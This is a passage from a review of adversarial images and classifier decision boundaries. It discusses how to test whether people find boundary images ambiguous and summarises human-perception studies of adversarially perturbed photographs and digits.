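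Curvature may also indicate which directions are worth showing to people. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) changed images along strongly curved directions and found that the score of the target class rose until it overtook the others. It concludes that networks use these directions as features of particular classes, and that removing the nearly flat ones should not noticeably change the networks' answers. A boundary image in a strongly curved direction would then test a feature that the network also relies on for ordinary photographs, though people may not be able to see it.

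### Which class is on the other side

A search that doesn't fix the second class in advance can reach different classes in different directions. Paiton and colleagues recorded the classes they reached in the 50 directions around each image and summarised the mix by its entropy. Entropy is zero if every direction leads to the same class and highest if all nine other classes appear equally often.

| Class of the photograph | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | WideResNet-70-16, standard | WideResNet-70-16, adversarially trained |
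|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Car | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Dog | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Frog | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| Horse | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Truck | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.79 |

Adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes in ResNet-50 but only six in the larger WideResNet-70-16. The average rose from 1.52 to 1.70 in ResNet-50 and only from 1.59 to 1.66 in WideResNet-70-16. Paiton and colleagues interpret the increase as meaning that the classes near a photograph become less closely related to it in meaning. This seems slightly at odds with the wheels on the ships. Adversarial training may make more recognisable changes necessary to move a photograph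 into another class, while also bringing a wider range of classes within reach.

On ImageNet, which has many closely related classes, the neighbouring class is often a near-synonym of the original. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) studied 289,244 adversarial examples that were made on one network and also misled another. In 71% of cases, the wrong label was among the misled network's top five for the unaltered photograph. Of the examples made from photographs of dogs and their relatives (130 classes), 84.6% received another label from the same group, compared with 44.3% for hoofed mammals (17 classes). These examples come from strong attacks and mostly lie well past the boundary, so they are indirect evidence about the neighbouring class. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) reports similar results for DeepFool, which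 stops near the boundary. The new labels are mostly similar to the old ones in both appearance and meaning, though occasionally two unrelated objects share a visual pattern.

If the network scores two breeds of terrier equally for an adversarial image, many people will find both labels plausible, but they might have said the same about the original photograph. The test would then appear to succeed even though the perturbation had contributed nothing. The experimenter should therefore fix the pair of classes in advance, choose classes that people can easily tell apart, and show the original photograph for comparison.

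### Points between two photographs

Bisecting between a photograph of a ship and one of a car seems the obvious way to combine features of both in one picture. Karimi and colleagues used bisection as a baseline for DeepDIG, their program with the two autoencoders. They wanted images that the classifier scored almost equally for two classes and that also resembled real ones, and they judged the resemblance by eye.

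On CIFAR-10, straight lines between randomly paired photographs reached the intended boundary in only 12% of attempts for a ResNet and 14% for a GoogLeNet, because the midpoints often landed in the region of some other class. DeepDIG succeeded in 71% and 74% of attempts, respectively. Pairing each photograph with the one most similar to it in the network's internal representation raised the success rate of straight lines to 38% for the GoogLeNet but only to 14% for the ResNet. On MNIST, with a small convolutional network, random pairs succeeded 79% of the time and DeepDIG 99%.

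Karimi and colleagues call the baseline pictures "sloppy" because one clothing image contained both trousers and a pullover. That was a defect for their purpose, but it is the desired result if people are meant to see both classes. They found DeepDIG's own images of digits and clothing indistinguishable from real ones, which suggests that people would see a single class. DeepDIG also approaches each boundary from both sides. In the published pictures, images on the boundary between "1" and "2" look like ordinary 1s when the search starts from a 1 and like ordinary 2s when it starts from a 2.

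Karimi and colleagues then used the generated images to describe the boundary as a whole. They drew straight lines between pairs of boundary images and counted how often the label changed from one point on the line to the next. The rate was 0.037 for the convolutional network on MNIST and 0.018 for a simpler, fully connected one, and they took the lower rate as a sign of a less complicated boundary. They also separated the two classes with a flat surface in the network's internal representation. This surface classified over 99% of ordinary test images correctly but only 37% to 83% of the boundary images. They treat low accuracy on the boundary images as another sign of complexity, though some loss is to be expected when the two classes are tied.

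Blending two photographs doesn't guarantee that people see both. In *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images*, Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues (2018) averaged pairs of ImageNet photographs pixel by pixel and showed each blend for 100 milliseconds. The 300 participants, who typed what they saw, reported one of the two objects in 70.5% of trials, both in 6.0% and neither in 23.2%. When they reported only one, it was usually from the photograph with stronger edges. VGG19, a standard network, also tended to pick one photograph, and when both it and people did, they picked the same one in 79% of blends. The blends mixed the photographs equally but were not chosen to make the network score the two classes equally. People might well have reported the second object more often with a longer look.

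In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) showed 81 participants blends of CIFAR-10 pictures, told them which two classes each blend contained, and asked them to estimate the proportions. For equal blends, the typical estimate was close to half and half, and average confidence was lowest, at 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.79 for blends of one part to nine. Estimates varied a lot between pictures. The average estimate for one equal blend of a bird and a cat was 99% bird.

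Because these participants knew the two classes, they couldn't answer "neither". In a small follow-up, eight people judged 100 blends without being told the classes and put 38.3% of the probability on classes that appeared in neither original image. Only two people judged each picture, so the exact figure may not replicate, but it agrees with the many "neither" responses in Gruber and colleagues' experiment. Blending adds features of the second class but also produces pictures that people can't identify.

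Ambiguity is also weaker evidence of a shared border when the image is a blend of two photographs, because a blend contains both objects wherever the network's border lies. To find out whether the network's tie between the two classes matters, the experimenter can show people other blends of the same photographs, including some that the network labels with confidence. If people are just as unsure about those, their uncertainty is not evidence of a shared border. The nearest boundary image of a single photograph is the harder test of the shared-border argument, since any sign of the second class must come from the perturbation.

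## Designing the human test

People shown a boundary image such as the altered ship may see the ship, the car, both or neither, and the test must distinguish these outcomes. Some well-known experiments on adversarial images can't, usually because they leave out one of the possible answers.

### Viewing time and masking

Observers with unlimited time can inspect details and change their minds, but those who see an image for well under a second have to rely on a first impression. The visual system keeps processing a picture briefly after it disappears, so experimenters who want to limit processing time usually follow the picture immediately with a mask, a patterned image that interrupts it.

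*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) suggests brief displays as one way to make the comparison with networks fairer. Many image classifiers process a picture in a single forward pass, which may correspond better to fast, early human vision than to slower deliberation. Elsayed and colleagues found that perturbations had a small effect on people's answers when images were shown for around 70 milliseconds. But brief displays make ordinary photographs harder to recognise. If observers call the altered ship a car in 20% of brief trials and the original ship a car in 15%, the perturbation accounts for only 5 percentage points.

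The shared-border argument isn't limited to brief viewing, so the main test should let people look at each picture for at least several seconds. A brief, masked display is a useful second condition. If a picture looks ambiguous only when shown briefly, the network's border may match people's first impressions but not their considered judgements.

### Which answers to offer

In a forced choice between "ship" and "car", people who see both and people who see neither must still pick one. Either group may answer at random, so an even split between the labels doesn't show that the picture resembles either class.

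Free naming avoids suggesting an answer, but it can miss partial knowledge. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, show this with adversarial speech, distorted recordings that a speech-recognition program transcribes as commands but people hear as noise. In an earlier test, no listener could transcribe the recordings. Lepori and Firestone made 54 such clips and played each one forwards and backwards, and listeners could tell which version contained English. In later experiments, listeners could also complete familiar phrases and solve simple sums spoken this way, although they couldn't easily transcribe the clips. Similarly, everyone might name the altered ship "a ship" even if the perturbation made "car" slightly more plausible to them.

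The most direct way to test whether people find boundary images ambiguous is to include "both", "neither" and "cannot tell" among the answers. "Neither" and "cannot tell" should be separate options, because a person may be sure that a smear is not a ship or a car, or may be undecided between the two. However, people differ in how readily they choose such options, and a cautious observer may answer "cannot tell" where a bolder one answers "ship", so it is worth giving one group the forced choice and another the fuller list.

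A longer list of classes lowers the agreement expected by chance and lets people name a third class, but they may not read the whole list. Firestone also suggests asking for more than one answer, since networks rank all their labels. Two people looking at Michelangelo's *David* might say "man" and "marble", and each might have given the other's answer second. For the altered ship, "car" as a second choice would be weak evidence of ambiguity, because people might also name it second for the original photograph, since ships and cars are both vehicles.

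### Control pictures

Even a picture with no trace of a car will get some "car" answers. The experimenter needs at least three comparison pictures to find out how many of these answers the perturbation causes:

- *The original photograph* shows how often people give the answer without any perturbation.
- *The photograph with random noise of the same size* shows how much general damage to the picture matters.
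- *The photograph with the perturbation turned upside down* keeps the perturbation's size and texture but moves its features to the wrong places.

Suppose people answer "car" or "both" for 3% of the original images, 6% of the noisy images, 8% of the images with a flipped perturbation and 25% of the boundary images. The arrangement of the perturbation then accounts for about 17 percentage points, the difference between the boundary images and the flipped ones. If the flipped images also get 25%, there is no evidence that people see anything specific to the network's tie between the two classes.

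The flipped perturbation is usually a better control than random noise, because perturbations from adversarially trained networks can contain large visible shapes, while random noise of the same l2 length looks like fine grain. Lepori and Firestone's reversed recordings are a similar control, because a clip has the same length, loudness and frequencies in either direction. The experimenter should also run the network on the image with the flipped perturbation, since it could be close to the boundary by chance.

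### Lapses and the point of subjective equality

One boundary image can't show how far a person's border is from the network's. For that, the experimenter can add the perturbation at several strengths, with 0 for the original photograph and 1 for the network's tie. Observers choose "ship" or "car" at each strength. The curve relating strength to the proportion of "car" answers is called a psychometric function. It often has an S shape, which the logistic formula describes:

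F(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − m)/w))

Here, s is the strength, and w sets how gradually the answers change. The value m is the point of subjective equality, where the observer chooses each label half the time.

Even for an obvious ship, people sometimes press the wrong key or look away. If an observer lapses in a fraction ℓ of the trials and then chooses at random, the expected proportion of "car" answers is

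P(s) = ℓ/2 + (1 − ℓ)F(s).

Suppose an observer has m = 4, w = 0.5 and a lapse rate of 4%:

| Strength of perturbation | "Car" without lapses | "Car" with lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 (network's tie) | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 88.1% | 86.6% |
| 6 | 98.2% | 96.3% |

This person needs a perturbation four times as strong as the network does to reach a tie between "ship" and "car". The lapse rate, ℓ, can be estimated from the original photograph, which obviously shows a ship. The person answers "car" in 2% of those trials, and since half of random answers are "ship", they lapse in about 4%. Subtracting ℓ/2 from the observed proportion of "car" answers and dividing by 1 − ℓ corrects for lapses. At the perturbation strength where the network is tied, this reduces the proportion from 2.2% to 0.2%, so nearly all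 of the person's "car" answers there were lapses.

If the person and the network had the same border, m would be close to 1. But even then, people might split their answers equally because the perturbation has ruined the picture, so the experimenter should repeat the series with "both" and "neither" among the answers. With a standard network, people may answer "ship" at every strength. There is then no point of subjective equality within the tested range, and extending the fitted curve to find one would be guesswork.

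Averaging answers across observers can create a misleading curve. Suppose half the observers switch to "car" at strength 2 and the other half at strength 6. At strength 4, the group's answers split evenly, although almost everyone is certain.

### When ten observers split five to five

The same problem arises with a single picture. Suppose five of ten observers answer "ship" and five answer "car". Response entropy measures how widely the answers spread:

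H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

where p_k is the proportion of answers with label k. It is zero if everyone agrees and 0.47 bits for a nine-to-one split. For a five-to-five split, it is −(0.5 × −1 + 0.5 × −1) = 1 bit, the highest value possible with two labels.

Five "car" answers out of ten could come from ten uncertain people or from two groups of five, each confident in a different answer. Only the first case would be evidence of perceptual ambiguity. Ten answers also give an imprecise estimate, since the 95% confidence interval for the proportion of "car" answers runs from about 19% to 81%.

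Repeated trials help to distinguish a group of uncertain people from a group split into two confident camps. Suppose each person sees the picture eight times, mixed in with many others. Someone who chooses at random between two labels has a 1 in 128 chance, or 2 × (1/2)⁸, of giving the same answer every time. Someone who clearly sees a ship says "ship" nearly every time. The experimenter can calculate the entropy of each person's answers and then average across people. The average is about 0.9 bits for ten uncertain people and close to zero for two confident camps. The first figure is slightly below 1 because eight random answers usually don't split evenly.

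Observers may, however, remember the picture and repeat their first answer, which makes people who are unsure look like separate groups who are each sure of their answer. Longer gaps between repeats reduce this problem. Confidence ratings are a check that needs only one showing. In *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100% after each choice. The networks labelled the pictures with 99.6% confidence, and the participants were far less confident. Participants' agreement with the networks on abstract patterns ranged from 5% to 59% depending on the picture, so an average over pictures would have hidden large differences.

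It is best to collect both kinds of evidence, because they can come apart:

| Answers from one person | Confidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Vary | Low | The person is unsure |
| Vary | High | The picture alternates between two clear interpretations, as the duck-rabbit drawing can |
| Stay the same | High | The person clearly sees one class |
| Stay the same | Low | The person has a weak preference or remembers an earlier answer |

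Low confidence still doesn't show whether both classes seem plausible or neither does, so these measures can't replace the "both" and "neither" options.

### The noise ceiling

When people disagree about a picture, no model can predict all their answers. The noise ceiling is the best score a model could reach despite this disagreement, and experimenters estimate it by predicting each person's answer from everyone else's. If seven of ten observers say "ship" and three say "car", the majority answer among the other nine is always "ship", which is right for seven observers and wrong for three, so the ceiling is 70%.

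Predicting each answer from the majority of the others fails for the pictures that matter most here, those on which people are evenly split. If five people answer "ship" and five answer "car", leaving out a "ship" answer leaves a majority for "car", and vice versa. Every prediction is wrong, so the estimated accuracy ceiling is 0%, although a coin toss would get half the answers right on average.

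Scoring probabilities instead of labels solves the problem. When a group is evenly split between "ship" and "car", a model that gives each label a probability of 0.5 has a penalty of −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit per answer, while a model that gives "ship" 0.9 and "car" 0.1 averages 1.74 bits. A tied network is therefore the best possible predictor of an evenly divided group. Like entropy, though, this score can't be used to tell whether the individuals were uncertain.

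### Can people decipher adversarial images?

Answer choices and scoring matter a great deal in a dispute over fooling images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune generated many of these images in 2015 and described some as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone tested this description in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) and also tested people on altered digits, photographs and computer-rendered objects.

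In seven of their eight experiments, Zhou and Firestone told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. In Experiment 3b, they simply asked "What is this?" They recruited 200 people online for each experiment except the last, for which they recruited 400. They mainly reported how many people, and how many images, showed agreement above chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the published data to calculate how often people and networks actually agreed.

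| Experiment | Task | People above chance | Images above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 fooling images: network's label or a random one | 98% | 94% | 74.2% | 50% |
| 2 | Same images: network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 3a | Same images: guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 79% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 3b | Same images and labels: "What is this?" | 90% | 81% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
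| 4 | Match a label to one of eight patterns like television static | 81% | 100% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 100 altered digits: choose among the nine other digits | 89% | 73% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| 6 | 22 photographs with a small altered patch: two labels | 87% | 100% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 7 | 106 altered 3D objects: two labels | 83% | 78% | 59.6% | 50% |

A high percentage of participants can score above chance even when average agreement with the network is low. In Experiment 3a, 88% of participants scored above chance, but average agreement was about five images out of 48. Two matches were enough for a person to count as above chance, and half of those with exactly one match counted too. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. None of the 335 participants in Experiments 3a and 3b agreed with the network on half the images or more.

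Firestone reviewed the reanalysis by Dujmović and colleagues for the journal, which published his comments with the paper. He compared the two measures to two ways of judging a diet that someone has called totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the description is wrong, even if most lose very little. Likewise, he argued, a large majority of people scoring above chance is good evidence that the images are not, as a rule, completely unrecognisable. In their reply, Dujmović and colleagues accepted that the two measures suit different questions. They also pointed out that Nguyen and colleagues had claimed only that unrecognisable images were possible, and had noted that some of their images were recognisable once people knew the label.

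A few images accounted for much of the agreement. One that the network labelled "chainlink fence" looked like a chainlink fence. For about three quarters of the images in Experiment 3a, the most common human answer was not the network's label, which ranked ninth on average. The number of images without above-chance agreement also depends on the statistical threshold. Dujmović and colleagues counted 21 of the 48 images as at or below chance, while Firestone counted only nine that were numerically below it. Either way, the participants' answers contained some information about the network's label, but usually not enough to identify it.

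### Changing the images and the wrong answers

Zhou and Firestone had anticipated that people might choose labels by superficial features, such as "bagel" for an orange-yellow blob. In Experiment 2 they offered the network's second choice as a harder alternative, and they concluded from the remaining agreement between people and the network that people recognised deeper features. Dujmović and colleagues objected that the network gave its first choice over 99% confidence, so its second choice might not be especially tempting to a person. They then ran five experiments, each with about 200 people.

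The first experiment showed people ten of the fooling images and asked them to choose among four labels for each. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels also fitted visible features, agreement fell to 28.5%, compared with 25% from guessing. For example, the network labelled a picture with a bright orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People could apparently narrow the picture down to a group of objects but not identify the network's choice within that group.

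Firestone criticised this as close to "double-dipping", because the researchers had picked wrong labels that looked plausible to them, then found that other people also thought them plausible. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledged the danger and didn't claim that agreement would be near chance with all 1,000 labels. But the same alternatives were available to the network, which still assigned near certainty to its own label. The experiment therefore shows that people and the network differ in how decisively they label the picture, even though 28.5% is a poor estimate of their overall agreement.

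The second experiment changed the images instead of the labels. Nguyen and colleagues had generated five images for each class, and a separate group of 100 people picked the ones that looked most and least like that class. People agreed with the network well above chance on the best images and below chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. The result for a class therefore depended on which image people saw, as it would in a boundary experiment that showed only one hand-picked image for each pair of classes.

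In the third experiment, participants chose among ten labels, so guessing would match the network's label 10% of the time. Average agreement with the network was about 26% for fooling images made with ImageNet networks. For images made with a network trained on handwritten digits, it was 13.5% for regular patterns and 10.4% for noise-like ones. The 13.5% was statistically above chance, but participants tended to answer "0" or "1" whatever they saw. After accounting for that tendency in 16 of the 20 digit images, Dujmović and colleagues found agreement of 10.2%. An experimenter can detect such habits by checking how often people give each label to the control pictures.

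In their fourth experiment, Dujmović and colleagues generated new noise patterns with a gradient attack and asked people which of three patterns matched a given class. Agreement was at chance, one in three, and was not significantly higher for any individual image. Firestone considered this the most interesting contribution, though he suspected that the limits of human eyesight explained the result.

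The last experiment tested whether the pictures were peculiar to one network. It used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. People agreed with that label above chance when the alternatives were random, but slightly below chance when the alternatives fitted the picture. The researchers chose the fitting alternatives guided by descriptions from a separate group of 20 people. This reduces the researchers' influence but doesn't remove the double-dipping problem. People agreed with one another more than with the networks, so random human answers can't fully explain the low agreement with the networks.

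Both sides' main findings can be true. Zhou and Firestone's data support their modest conclusion that people can predict networks' mistakes better than the word "unrecognizable" suggests. The experiments by Dujmović and colleagues show that this ability is weak for many images and depends heavily on the alternatives. Those experiments do little to support the idea that people and networks classify such pictures in the same way.

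### Guessing a label is different from seeing the class

Even strong agreement in these experiments would not show that the pictures were ambiguous. Someone who clearly sees a ship could notice a round smear near the bottom, remember that a machine had made a mistake, and correctly guess that the machine's label was "car". The guess would show that the smear carries information about the network's label, but the person would still classify the picture as a ship.

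The altered digits in Experiment 5 are the closest of these pictures to a typical boundary image, since each one began as a clear example of a class. But participants could not choose the original digit and had to say which other digit the machine had given as its label, so their answers don't show whether they found two digits plausible. Most of the other pictures were also well past any boundary. The network's confidence in its wrong label was over 75% for the photographs and over 95% for the 3D objects.

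Experiment 3b does not fully answer this objection. Agreement hardly changed when participants gave their own label instead of guessing the machine's, but they still had to choose one of 48 labels and couldn't say "none of these". Zhou and Firestone doubted that people truly recognised most of the images. They distinguished looking like something from appearing to be that thing, as when a cloud resembles a dog without anyone taking it for one. Experimenters testing a decision boundary should first ask people what the picture is, and allow "both" and "neither" as answers. If they also want people to guess the network's answer, they should ask that afterwards.

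### Matching the constraints on people and networks

Firestone argues more generally that people and networks may behave differently even when they have similar underlying abilities. He distinguishes competence, what a system knows or can do in principle, from performance, what it does under practical limits. For example, babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that the dropping results more from clumsy hands than from ignorance of gravity.

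He recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, for instance by filtering its pictures through a model of the retina. They can put the machine's limits on people, for instance by giving them a fixed list of labels. Or they can give each a task suited to it. An earlier study found that people's ability to recognise an object drops sharply when a cropped piece of a photograph becomes slightly too small, while a network's accuracy declines gradually. But the researchers had selected the pieces using human observers. When others selected pieces for the network, its accuracy dropped sharply too.

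Eyesight is the most relevant human limit for boundary images. If people see only a ship, their eyes may have missed the perturbation, or they may have seen it and not counted it as evidence of a car. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could put a model of the eye in front of the network and search for a new boundary image. If people found that image ambiguous, eyesight would probably account for much of the original difference. Whatever the explanation, the human and network borders would still differ at the original image.

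Dujmović and colleagues doubt that the limits of human eyesight are the main reason people and networks disagree about the adversarial images they studied. The same algorithm produced some images that people could match to the network's label and others that they couldn't, and there is no obvious reason why only the second kind would depend on detail people can't see. Networks also make mistakes after plainly visible changes, such as a new colour or an unusual pose. These arguments are convincing for the patterns with visible shapes, but weaker for noise-like images and weaker still for the tiny perturbations that bring a photograph to a standard network's decision boundary.

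Firestone doesn't expect every difference to disappear under fair conditions. Some networks failed to learn to tell whether two simple shapes were the same or different. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Limits on eyesight or on the available answers could hardly explain that failure, because people did better than the networks and both chose between the same two labels. He also accepts that a single experiment may not match every constraint.

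Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of human competence. In a boundary experiment, showing people the original photograph guards against this by measuring how often they answer "ship" when the picture is plainly a ship.

Deciding which constraints are superficial is harder. Firestone treats the fixed list of labels as a limit on how a network can respond, like a baby's clumsy hands. But an ordinary classifier never learns to recognise non-objects, so it may lack the ability to tell that an image fits none of the labels, not just a way to report it. Restricting people to the same labels makes the two sets of answers easier to compare, but it hides this possible difference. A forced choice can therefore show whether people and the network lean towards the same class, but finding out whether a boundary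 image is ambiguous requires the fuller list of answers.

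## What people see in images made from standard networks

A standard network's boundary lies close to almost every photograph, so an image altered just enough to reach it should look unchanged to most people. Experiments broadly support this, although most tested whether the images mislead people, not whether people find them ambiguous. Some also found that perturbations computed on networks shift people's answers slightly in the direction the networks predict, an effect that needs careful interpretation.

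### Altered digits that people still read

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues altered MNIST digits to mislead LeNet, a small convolutional network. Their program calculates which pixels would most raise the score of a chosen wrong digit while lowering the scores of the others. It turns the best two pixels fully white, recalculates, and repeats until the network chooses that digit or the program reaches a limit. It succeeded in 97% of 270,000 attempts, and the successful ones changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average.

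They then asked people online whether each picture was a digit and, if so, which one. People correctly named 95.3% of unaltered digits, 90% of those in which the program had changed fewer than 112 pixels (14.29%), and 71% of those in which it had changed more. The typical successful image is therefore well inside the range people read easily. The sample sizes are a little unclear because the paper gives a total of 349 participants, but its three groups add up to 461.

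People made about five extra errors per hundred on the altered digits below the threshold. Papernot and colleagues don't report which digits people named by mistake, so people may have seen the network's chosen digit or just had trouble reading a messier picture. The perturbations may contain features of the chosen digit. When the program started from a blank picture, it produced shapes that Papernot and colleagues could clearly recognise as 0, 2, 3 and 5. For these digits, at least, the pixels that raise the network's score partly match the strokes people look for.

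Harding, Rajivan and colleagues ran a larger test without time limits in *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*. One group of 300 people saw digits made with Papernot and colleagues' method, and another 300 saw digits made with FGSM, the one-step attack. The experimenters picked the most heavily altered examples for both groups.

| Task | Papernot's method | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
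| Name an unaltered digit | 96.8% correct | 97.8% correct |
| Name an altered digit | 94.2% | 82.7% |
| Altered digit and its original: same digit? | 97.9% | 95.0% |
| Altered digit and an example of the network's wrong answer: different digits? | 99.7% | 94.8% |

The last row is the most useful for judging ambiguity. If an altered 3 looked equally like a 3 and an 8, people should often have accepted it as the same digit as a plain 8. They almost never did with Papernot's method, and they did in about 5% of trials with FGSM. But the FGSM images had much larger changes, and there was no control with a flipped perturbation to show how much of that 5% came from general damage to the image.

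Harding and colleagues also asked people to rate the similarity of two pictures from 0 to 10. People rated digits altered by Papernot's method as steadily less similar to the originals as the change grew, with a drop of about 1.1 points for an average image. They therefore noticed the added pixels but didn't count them as evidence of another digit. Papernot and colleagues had tested only whether people could still name the digit, though they wrote that humans cannot perceive the perturbation.

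### Photographs shown for 63 milliseconds

Digits are simple line drawings, and many of Zhou and Firestone's pictures were abstract patterns or had conspicuous changes. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues used ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbages. They designed each perturbation on ten networks at once, because one that misleads many networks is more likely to mislead another network, and perhaps a person. In front of each network they added a layer that blurred the picture more towards its edges, as the human eye does. They changed pixel values by up to 32 of the 255 grey levels, which is enough for people to notice.

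The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by a rapid series of masks. They then pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". As a control, the experimenters added the same perturbation upside down. The upright perturbations misled two networks not used in their design in 57% to 89% of cases, while the flipped ones misled them in at most 1.5%.

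People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbations. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) republished the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and reported an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher than in the control (95% confidence interval). Accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in only 61 of 91 cases, counting each person once for each pair of classes they saw.

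People may have made the extra mistakes because the perturbation gave a cat features of a dog, or only because it removed features of the cat. The flipped control can't fully separate these explanations, because an upright perturbation follows the animal's outline and may obscure the parts a person needs to recognize it, while a flipped one falls mostly elsewhere. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their perturbations often disrupted the edges of objects.

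Their "false" condition avoids this problem. They perturbed a photograph of a third class, such as an aeroplane, towards either "cat" or "dog", and participants had to choose between those two labels. Obscuring the aeroplane would not by itself favour either label, yet people chose the targeted one more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. The largest change here was 40 grey levels. This is good evidence that the perturbations carry information about the intended class, but it doesn't show that anyone thought the aeroplane looked like a dog, because "aeroplane" wasn't an available answer.

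The response times are weak evidence of ambiguity. When the true class was available, people took longer on average to classify the perturbed pictures than the unaltered or flipped ones, though only two of these comparisons were statistically significant. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that features of the two classes may have competed, making people less confident, but obscured edges would probably slow people down too.

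### The cat that looks like a dog

One photograph of a cat from this work appears to pass for a dog after the perturbation, even when viewed without a time limit. Elsayed and colleagues thought it already looked more like a dog when no pixel had changed by more than 8 grey levels. The resemblance weakened when they removed the blurring layer or used fewer networks.

The picture wasn't part of the experiment, and these judgements are the researchers' own. They chose it because the original cat already looked rather like a dog, and they say that typical pictures in the experiment didn't fool people who had unlimited time. If a photograph starts near a person's own border between cats and dogs, a modest change may be enough to move it across. Such a picture is weak evidence about photographs that start far from the border.

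Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test online with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. The perturbation therefore still has some effect with longer viewing, but people chose the original animal in over 86% of trials. The researchers accept that obscured features may explain part of the difference.

### Which picture looks more like a cat?

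Perturbations of 32 grey levels are much larger than necessary to change a standard network's classification. To detect the effect of smaller ones, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. Instead of naming the object, participants chose which version looked, for example, more cat-like. Both versions plainly showed the same object, so participants couldn't choose between them just by recognizing it. The pictures stayed on the screen until the participant chose.

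The researchers used iterative FGSM on six networks to design perturbations that still worked after small changes in angle, size and position. They limited the change to any pixel to 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels. Each experiment had four conditions, with about 100 people in each.

| Experiment | The two pictures | Participants | Preference above 50%, 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat altered to raise the networks' "cat" score, and the same cat altered to lower it | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
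| 3 | Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object altered towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The other conditions used different classes. In every condition, people preferred the picture that the networks scored higher, and the preference grew with the size of the perturbation. The preference was statistically reliable in all three experiments, even at 2 grey levels.

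The results of Experiments 2 and 3 could have simpler explanations. An alteration that raises the "cat" score might just sharpen the picture, and a mirrored perturbation might be harder to see than the original. Experiment 4 is the most convincing because participants saw the same kind of pair throughout, but chose the more cat-like picture in some blocks and the more truck-like one in others. Always choosing the sharper or more distorted picture would therefore give them no advantage. The question was odd, though, since participants might have to decide which of two omelettes looked more like a cat.

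The effect is very small, though. At 2 grey levels, people in Experiment 4 chose the predicted picture in 52% of trials, while a network that hadn't been used to make the perturbations selected it in 85.3%. Inattention can account for only part of the gap. If people had guessed in half the trials, the rate in the others would still have been 54%.

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which apply small filters across a picture, with those from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of it directly. People saw one picture of each kind and chose the one that looked more like the intended class. They favoured the self-attention version by 10 to 13 percentage points. The self-attention perturbations followed edges in the photograph more closely. Adding the layer that imitates the eye gave no reliably strong increase in the effect,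 so that layer mattered less than Elsayed and colleagues had suspected.

### What a 52% preference says about ambiguity

A person can find one omelette very slightly more cat-like than another without finding either plausible as a cat. A simple model illustrates how much these two judgements can differ. Suppose a person's impression of how cat-like a picture is varies between looks with a standard deviation of 1. They call the picture a cat when the impression is above zero, and their impression of an omelette averages −4.

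If a perturbation raises the average for one copy of the omelette by 0.07, the person will choose that copy over the other in about 52% of pairs. But if asked whether the picture is a cat, they will say yes about 4 times in 100,000 instead of 3. To put the omelette on the person's own decision boundary, the perturbation would have to raise the average by 4, nearly 60 times as much.

The starting value of −4 is invented, and a picture nearer the border would need a smaller push. Still, the model explains why paired comparisons can detect an effect that almost disappears when people name single images. People made relatively few errors when classifying single altered images, even at 16 grey levels, so Veerabadran and colleagues concluded that the perturbations hadn't changed the apparent class.

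A 52% average could also include a few pictures that really do look like both classes. Veerabadran and colleagues checked for this in Experiment 4 and found no sign that a few unusual pictures caused the effect. Their results support some overlap between the features that people and networks use but, as Reznik and colleagues argued, not necessarily a shared decision boundary.

### Recognisable shapes in the perturbations

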